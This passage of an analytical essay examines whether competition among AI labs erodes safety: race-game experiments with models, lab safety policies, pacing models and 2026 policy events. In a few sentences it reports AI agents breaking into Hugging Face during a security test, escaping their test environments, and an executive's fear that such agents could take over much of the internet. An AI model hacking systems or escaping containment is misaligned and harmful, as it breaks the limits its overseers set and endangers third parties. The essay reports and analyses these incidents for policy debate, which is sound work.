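Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players and found that adding competitors had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development in 33% of rounds when it was last and 20% when it was leading. But when its instructions described a company executive who liked risk, the pattern reversed, and it chose unsafe development in 50% of rounds when last and 63% when leading.

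It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next position in only 22% of tests and the expected payoff in 17%. Pham and colleagues did not give this full test to the larger models, which would probably do better. For now, these results are a poor guide to how people or companies would behave.

### Safety testing under pressure

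Evidence from real labs is more relevant but harder to interpret. In April 2025 The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. According to the *Financial Times*, some testers had only days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automated tests may have let it do similar checks in less time, but they can't fully replace testers who need weeks to find an unexpected problem.

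OpenAI seems to have been more careful before it released GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had a critical level of hacking ability. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's safety policy, and no earlier model had reached it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September and said that Astra needed stronger safeguards during development and before release.

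Two days later the company released Astra with protections that OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened. A lab that cared only about speed would probably not have warned the public about its own model, though customers also learned from the warning how powerful Astra was. The release came 27 days after the first announcement, so any delay the rating caused after that announcement was less than a month.

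### What the labs promise if a rival goes ahead

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have safety policies that depend partly on what their competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* says the company will not release a model with a high level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the critical level, it also requires safeguards during development.

But OpenAI added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reports that this clause drew criticism. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remained the foundation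 of its approach.

The condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet when rivals are careless. If a rival's model already lets criminals plan a kind of attack, a second model with the same ability may add little danger, so OpenAI could argue that weaker safeguards would do little harm. Another lab with the same clause could then use OpenAI's decision to justify weakening its own safeguards. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective limits this, but only if OpenAI can compare its safeguards with a rival's.

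Anthropic's earlier policy did not depend on what competitors did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

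Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise in February 2026, when it released version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). The company's Jared Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to following the stricter measures only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The company argues that if a careful lab paused alone, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research.

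That argument may be correct. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. But Anthropic notes that the situation it fears had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before it had been tested. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the change as a matter of trust and asks how far the company broke its promises. Rivals and governments now have less reason to rely on a similar promise from any lab, because they have seen one lab drop its promise under competitive pressure.

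This is the clearest case of competition weakening a lab's stated commitments, since Anthropic itself gives competition as a reason. It doesn't prove the company takes fewer precautions in practice. The new policy requires Anthropic to publish safety goals, report regularly on the risks of its models and get some outside review. These measures can expose careless decisions, but Anthropic says the goals are not hard commitments, so missing one need not delay a model.

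### Can companies compete to be safe?

Dario Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also make labs more careful, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". A lab shows that a responsible practice is possible, and its rivals copy it because they want the same employees, customers and good publicity. He says that Anthropic has asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices persuaded them to join, and that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in those practices.

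He also admits that leading gives a lab more influence on the others but speeds up the whole field.

Some evidence suggests that good practices spread. Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, OpenAI released the first version of its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. GovAI notes that such policies became a basis for laws in California and New York and for the European Union's AI Act. This may be the strongest point in favour of the race to the top, because a company can't drop a legal requirement as easily as it can rewrite its own policy. But governments were also pressing companies for safety commitments at the time, so the labs may not have been copying each other.

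The evidence on recruiting is weaker. Amodei gives no figures and clearly benefits if people believe the story. Still, it is plausible that rivals would copy a cheap practice that helps a lab recruit. If a practice attracts ten researchers whom a lab values at $20 million each, it is worth $200 million, and rivals have good reason to copy it if it costs less than that.

Delaying a release is much more expensive. If a lab with Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion held back a new model for three months and its revenue over that period fell by a tenth, it would lose about $2 billion. It would have to win over a hundred such researchers to make up for that. Competition for staff may therefore lead labs to run better tests and publish more reports without making any of them willing to fall behind.

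Labs sometimes accept delays, as Anthropic did when it held back Claude Mythos Preview for months. But the delay also protected the model from distillation, so safety was not the only benefit. OpenAI later made Astra widely available less than a month after warning that the model might be critically dangerous, so OpenAI apparently felt little pressure to match Anthropic's delay.

The promise to pause is the hardest test of Amodei's argument. Anthropic made that promise in 2023 and kept it in its policy for more than two years. But OpenAI added an exception to its framework for when rivals are careless, and Anthropic later made its strictest commitments conditional too. In the same essay, Amodei calls for laws that would limit how fast labs can develop AI. Labs would hardly need such laws if the market rewarded them for slowing down.

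## Do rivals have to race, or can they slow down together?

Amodei wants a law because he doesn't expect labs to slow down enough voluntarily. But a lab that refuses to slow down alone may still prefer that all labs slow down together. Whether they can do so depends on what each would gain by speeding up while the others held back.

### Two games that look the same

Suppose Alder and Birch, the two imaginary labs, each choose whether to develop their next model slowly or to race. If both go slowly, each makes $30 billion. If both race, they spend more on compute and each makes $20 billion. If only one races, it wins the whole market and makes $40 billion, while the other makes nothing. Alder's profit comes first in each cell.

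| | Birch goes slowly | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder goes slowly | $30 billion, $30 billion | $0, $40 billion |
| Alder races | $40 billion, $0 | $20 billion, $20 billion |

Alder and Birch each make more by racing, whatever the other does. So both race, and each ends up $10 billion worse off than if both had gone slowly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to go slowly would do little to prevent this, because each lab would profit from breaking it.

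Now suppose that if anyone races, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that wipes out both labs' profits. Every figure halves except those for going slowly together.

| | Birch goes slowly | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder goes slowly | $30 billion, $30 billion | $0, $20 billion |
| Alder races | $20 billion, $0 | $10 billion, $10 billion |

Alder now does best by doing whatever Birch does. This is an assurance game. Both labs may still race, but if both go slowly, neither has a reason to speed up. With these figures, Alder should go slowly if it thinks Birch is more likely than not to do the same.

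The game changes from one to the other when the chance of disaster reaches 25%. At that point, racing alone is worth 0.75 × $40 billion, or $30 billion, the same as going slowly together. The labs also have to agree about the danger. If Alder puts the chance of disaster at 50% but Birch puts it at 10%, Birch expects $36 billion from racing alone, so it will race. If Alder knows this, it will race too.

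Martin describes the labs' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. If the labs mean what they say, their position is probably closer to an assurance game, in which each would slow down if it were confident the other would too. In a true prisoner's dilemma, assurance wouldn't help, because a lab that was certain of its rival's restraint would still gain more by racing.

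### Is AI really a race?

People who race may be wrong to do so. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines champions playing chess as hard as they can in a room where all the prizes are for checkers. Their playing chess does not make it a chess tournament. She compares AI developers to cities that each haul a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies can do the same, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. A city shouldn't want the biggest horse just because other cities are hauling theirs in.

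Grace's point matters because people use the race to justify imposing risks on others and to dismiss cooperation as hopeless. But her comparison leaves out that a disaster caused by one AI lab could hurt everyone, including labs that held back. Soldiers hidden in a horse attack the city that let them in, so a cautious city can protect itself by leaving its horse outside.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) dispute the idea that the United States and China are in an AI race. The White House's AI Action Plan compares AI to the space race, but they argue that AI has no finish line like the Moon landing. In their view, a country could win only by permanently disabling its rival, through conquest or a credible threat of annihilation. Otherwise, the leader would gain a temporary advantage, and its discoveries would soon help the country behind.

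Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines. Those leads depend on factories, huge investment and practical know-how, which are harder to copy than an algorithm. They still think an American lead in AI is worth having, but want the government to weigh its benefits against its drawbacks, as it does with medicines or cars, instead of treating speed as the overriding goal. Their argument is weakest if AI research starts to accelerate itself, since a short lead could then be worth far more than it has been so far.

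Prasad and Welch also think nobody ever wins the competition for good, but they draw the opposite conclusion, that the United States has to stay ahead all the time. They worry that China's leaders might see a brief period of equality as their last chance to attack Taiwan. Prasad and Welch also point out that economic strength decided the Second World War, as the Allies outproduced enemies whose forces were initially better. They would make an exception to their case for competing only if concerns about human survival became overwhelming.

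But an American lead can also be dangerous, because a rival that expects its position to weaken may attack while it still can. One of their own examples is Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders expected their position to get worse. Arbel and Tokson likewise warn that a country might strike first if it thought its rival was about to build a decisive weapon. Each side's investment can then convince the other it must invest more, a pattern that scholars of international relations call a security dilemma.

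### How much danger makes restraint worthwhile?

In the payoff tables, each lab chooses only once, but real labs can watch each other and change course. Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that can do this. At every moment, each chooses a speed from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (racing).

Meanwhile, safety research and public institutions improve at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1. Their progress sets a safety threshold, which is the most capable AI the world can handle at a given time. There is no danger while both companies stay at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, a disaster could end both companies' profits at any time, and the risk may grow as the leading company gets further above the threshold.

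A company's own progress raises its profit at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate *β*. Suppose *α* is 0.5 a year, *β* is 0.3 and *g* is 0.5. If both companies race, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 a year. If both slow to the speed of safety, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow half as fast. So pacing together costs each company (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 a year in lost growth. Both gain from it if the effective risk of disaster from racing is above 0.10 a year, or slightly under a 10% chance each year. (The effective risk is the constant risk that would make racing worth as much as it is under the actual, changing risk.)

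A company loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. It gives up half of its own growth, (1 − *g*)*α* = 0.25 a year, and the rival doesn't slow down to offset any of that loss. Between 0.10 and 0.25, a company therefore benefits from slowing down only if its rival does too.

| Effective risk of disaster, per year | What the companies do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | They race, because pacing can't last |
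| 0.10 to 0.25 | They either race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 0.25 | They can pace, and always racing is no longer a stable choice |

Two companies can therefore keep racing even when both would be better off if they stopped. The leader could reduce the danger for a while by waiting for its rival, but if the rival then kept racing, the leader would have given up its advantage for a short period of safety. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that tries this ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start.

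Rivals' ability to watch each other makes restraint possible. If the risk is a constant 0.15 a year and the companies discount future profit at a rate of 0.3 a year, then in the model permanent pacing is worth five years of current profit to each company, and permanent racing is worth four. If one company raced while the other kept to the slower speed forever, the racer would get ten and the other two, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But if the other company reacts at once by racing too, the first gets only four, less than the five it would have got by pacing.

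Faster safety research makes restraint less of a sacrifice, because companies then don't have to slow down as much. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two limits in the table fall from 0.10 and 0.25 to 0.04 and 0.10. But if AI is already far beyond the safety threshold, the companies may race anyway, because safety would take too long to catch up and they would be in danger throughout.

The model leaves out several things that matter for AI. It has only two companies, and both know the risk and can see where the safety threshold is. Real labs disagree about the risk and the threshold. On the other hand, the model assumes that companies care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that also cared about harm to the public would be easier to restrain.

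### Why secrecy makes restraint harder

In a second version of the model, each company sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys its technology, after a fixed delay. A company that secretly speeds up can build a lead during the delay, and it keeps that lead even if its rival then starts racing.

The longest delay that pacing can survive depends on the risk. If the effective risk is above the upper limit of 0.25, pacing can survive any delay. With the figures above, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a longest delay of about 22 months at a constant risk of 0.15 a year, and about four months at 0.11, where pacing is only slightly better than racing. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview at least three and a half months before the public could use anything similar, so secrecy of that length could matter if the labs thought the danger was modest.

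Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that companies would benefit from letting outside evaluators such as METR report on models before release. Armstrong and colleagues' finding that labs take more risks when they know a race is close doesn't necessarily contradict this, because in their model each team chooses its level of caution once and can't respond to what the others do. Information about rivals is more useful when a lab can punish a broken promise than when it can only see that it might lose.

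### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By September it had 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, because each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the statement helped to create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. In an assurance game, such common knowledge can help even if the statement binds nobody.

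Events that summer made the danger easier to imagine. During a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By 2 September, Anthropic had also paused some of its training after similar incidents, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

Ten days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

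Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each lab with the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek an understanding with China. Anthropic committed only to the first. Parekh reports that Altman, Musk, Google DeepMind's head Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all supported the essay within hours. Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, disagreed, and Washington then called the idea a hoax.

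OpenAI soon had to slow down for its own reasons. It paused training after agents escaped from their test environments, and in late September it cancelled the release of a model over safety concerns. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release delayed the company by somewhere between weeks and months. It has also had to notify more than 100 organisations about its agents' behaviour. OpenAI slowed down without needing an agreement with anyone, and its delays suggest that a slightly slower lab might not always finish later.

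On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary promise of internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing yourselves. The accord sets no speed limit, so Gan expects it won't slow the race. It could still help later, because companies can't enforce a speed limit unless someone can check it. The six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026).

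### A speed limit for AI that improves AI

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay with five principles for a law. As Parekh summarises them, companies at or near the frontier would have to assess risks whenever they began to train a model or use it internally. The government or licensed testers could block both training and release. Evaluators would work inside the labs, and companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety.

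The remaining principle is a waiting period before a lab can use a much more capable model to help build its successors. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first. In the meantime, Anthropic will wait 14 days, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company has also delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Parekh adds that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, on top of dozens who had already moved.

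The length of the wait makes a large difference. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released a model every 51 days on average. If a lab finished models at that rate and the rule applied to each, a 14-day wait would keep its newest model out of capability research just over a quarter of the time. With a wait of 60 days or more, the lab would never use its newest model for this research, because it would finish the next one before the wait ended.

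Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the delay of 14 days per model generation is hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if humanity is six generations away from losing control, the delays would postpone that by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He argues that a company that might destroy the world should delay that outcome even if its rivals don't.

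The delay to training is a greater sacrifice. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, falling six weeks behind leaves a lab's models with a time horizon about a quarter shorter than they would otherwise have. Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% early on the day of the announcement, although AI shares had fallen after Amodei's first essay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives rivals slightly less reason to assume that investors will punish restraint.

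Amodei calls these measures experiments, so Anthropic can drop them, whereas a law would be harder to abandon. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

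The SAFE AI Act comes closest to pacing, because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase.

### Should one lab stop first?

Some critics want labs to stop without waiting for a law or for each other. In the autumn of 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued against this idea, which he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a passage in which his first choice is a pause that everyone joins, including governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. If both fail, he wants careful labs to build as large a lead as they can and use it to work on safety before releasing their most powerful AI.

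Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this last plan is functionally the same as racing to dominate everyone else. Both start from the belief that the good side has to get there first. Defenders of the plan can reply that the lead has a different purpose, but rivals can see only how fast a lab is moving, so they have the same reason to hurry in either case.

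The main argument against stopping alone is that less careful labs would take over, which is the argument Anthropic gave when it dropped its promise to pause. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, adds that labs need a lead and some market power to afford expensive precautions. He also thinks there is no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so he sees less to gain from stopping immediately.

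A pause can also be conditional. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one lab stop research on new capabilities, move its staff to safety and products, and start again if nobody follows. The lab could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than first agreeing a definition with everyone else. Irving doubts that a promise to pause if others do would be any simpler, because a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies rarely do.

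A trial pause could be worthwhile even if it will probably fail. In the assurance game above, each lab makes $20 billion more if both go slowly than if both race. If a short pause would cost Alder $2 billion, it is worth trying if the chance that Birch follows is above one in ten. The case for pausing is much weaker if Alder could lose its place for good during the pause, as it might if AI research were accelerating quickly.

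### Who gains from a slowdown?

Karpf argues that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was already ahead and already did much of what it wanted governments to require. Rules can protect large companies. Inspections that cost $50 million a year would take about 0.06% of Anthropic's annual revenue but 5% of the revenue of a company that earns $1 billion.

The November proposals partly address this, because they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Unlike the cost of an inspection, a limit on speed holds back the leader first and gives followers time to copy it, so it may be worse for Anthropic than for a smaller rival. But a rule that stopped followers from crossing the same capability threshold later would protect the leader again.

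Customers have a separate reason to be suspicious when rivals agree to slow down. Companies that race spend more and finish sooner than companies that coordinate, so such an agreement can raise the rivals' profits even when there is no danger. Competition law exists partly to prevent these agreements, and Amodei admits that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support.

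A law requiring every company to slow down would avoid the problem, since the companies would not be making a private deal. Companies might also show some restraint without an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company watches the other and responds. But AI labs with different products and secret models would find it hard to know what counts as slowing down unless they discussed it.

Somebody also has to check that the labs keep their word. Karpf doubts that evaluators inside a lab will stay independent. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the lab staff beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs there, while those paid equally well by the lab's own funders are hardly outsiders. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron before the energy company collapsed. Bank supervisors do better because the law gives them their position and banks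 face serious penalties.

Anthropic's removal of evidence from METR's published assessment supports Karpf's concern, though the company had a legitimate reason to keep research secrets from its rivals. Amodei's November plan is closer to bank supervision because it would give licensed testers the power to block a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also welcomes Amodei's insistence that a federal law should let states pass stricter rules and should not protect companies from lawsuits. State rules and lawsuits would keep some pressure on the labs even if the evaluators were too friendly.

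### Can the United States afford to slow down?

An American law would not bind Chinese labs. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average. If American labs slowed to half speed and Chinese labs kept their pace, a seven-month lead would disappear in 14 months. The lead would probably last longer in practice, because Chinese labs would have fewer new American models to copy.

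Parrack argues that these few months are the wrong lead to worry about. He says the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China. He uses "pacing" to mean limiting the compute that labs spend on research while they continue to deploy AI. The United States could therefore slow its research and still run about nine times as many AI workers as China in its economy and armed forces. If China spent half of its compute on research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left as China (8.5 units to 0.5).

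More compute also speeds up research, though less than proportionally. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which may make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. On that estimate, the American lab could match the Chinese lab's pace of research with less than a third of its compute and use the rest for safety, security or serving customers. If it began to fall behind, it could speed up again.

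Security may matter more than either advantage. A lead is of little use if a rival can steal the finished model, and Parrack notes that American labs are not on course to protect themselves against a hostile government. Slowing down would give them time to improve their security.

He also considers how the argument could fail. China might combine all its compute in a single project while American companies kept competing with each other. Even then, four American companies with equal shares of their country's compute would each have more than twice as much as the whole Chinese project. A failure of export controls would be more serious, because the argument depends on China remaining short of chips. This is one reason Amodei wants tighter controls alongside a slowdown. He recommends three chip bills, which Mowshowitz supports.

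But tighter controls may make China less willing to cooperate. A country that expects its rival to keep nine times as much compute has reason to see a joint slowdown as making its own disadvantage permanent. So far the two governments have taken a smaller step. During China's state visit in September, the White House moved to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in his November essay. With a hotline, both countries would learn about accidents that might change their view of the danger, though it wouldn't limit how fast either one develops AI.

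Checking a limit on research would be difficult even if China agreed to one. Inspectors might find large data centres fairly easily, but their chips can serve customers in the morning and run experiments at night. The limit could also be on the wrong thing. Prasad and Welch's editor recalls that naval treaties between the world wars defined the competition at sea, but when war came, many people were shocked by how much more aircraft carriers mattered than battleships. Similarly, a limit on compute could miss the most important advances in AI if they came from better algorithms.
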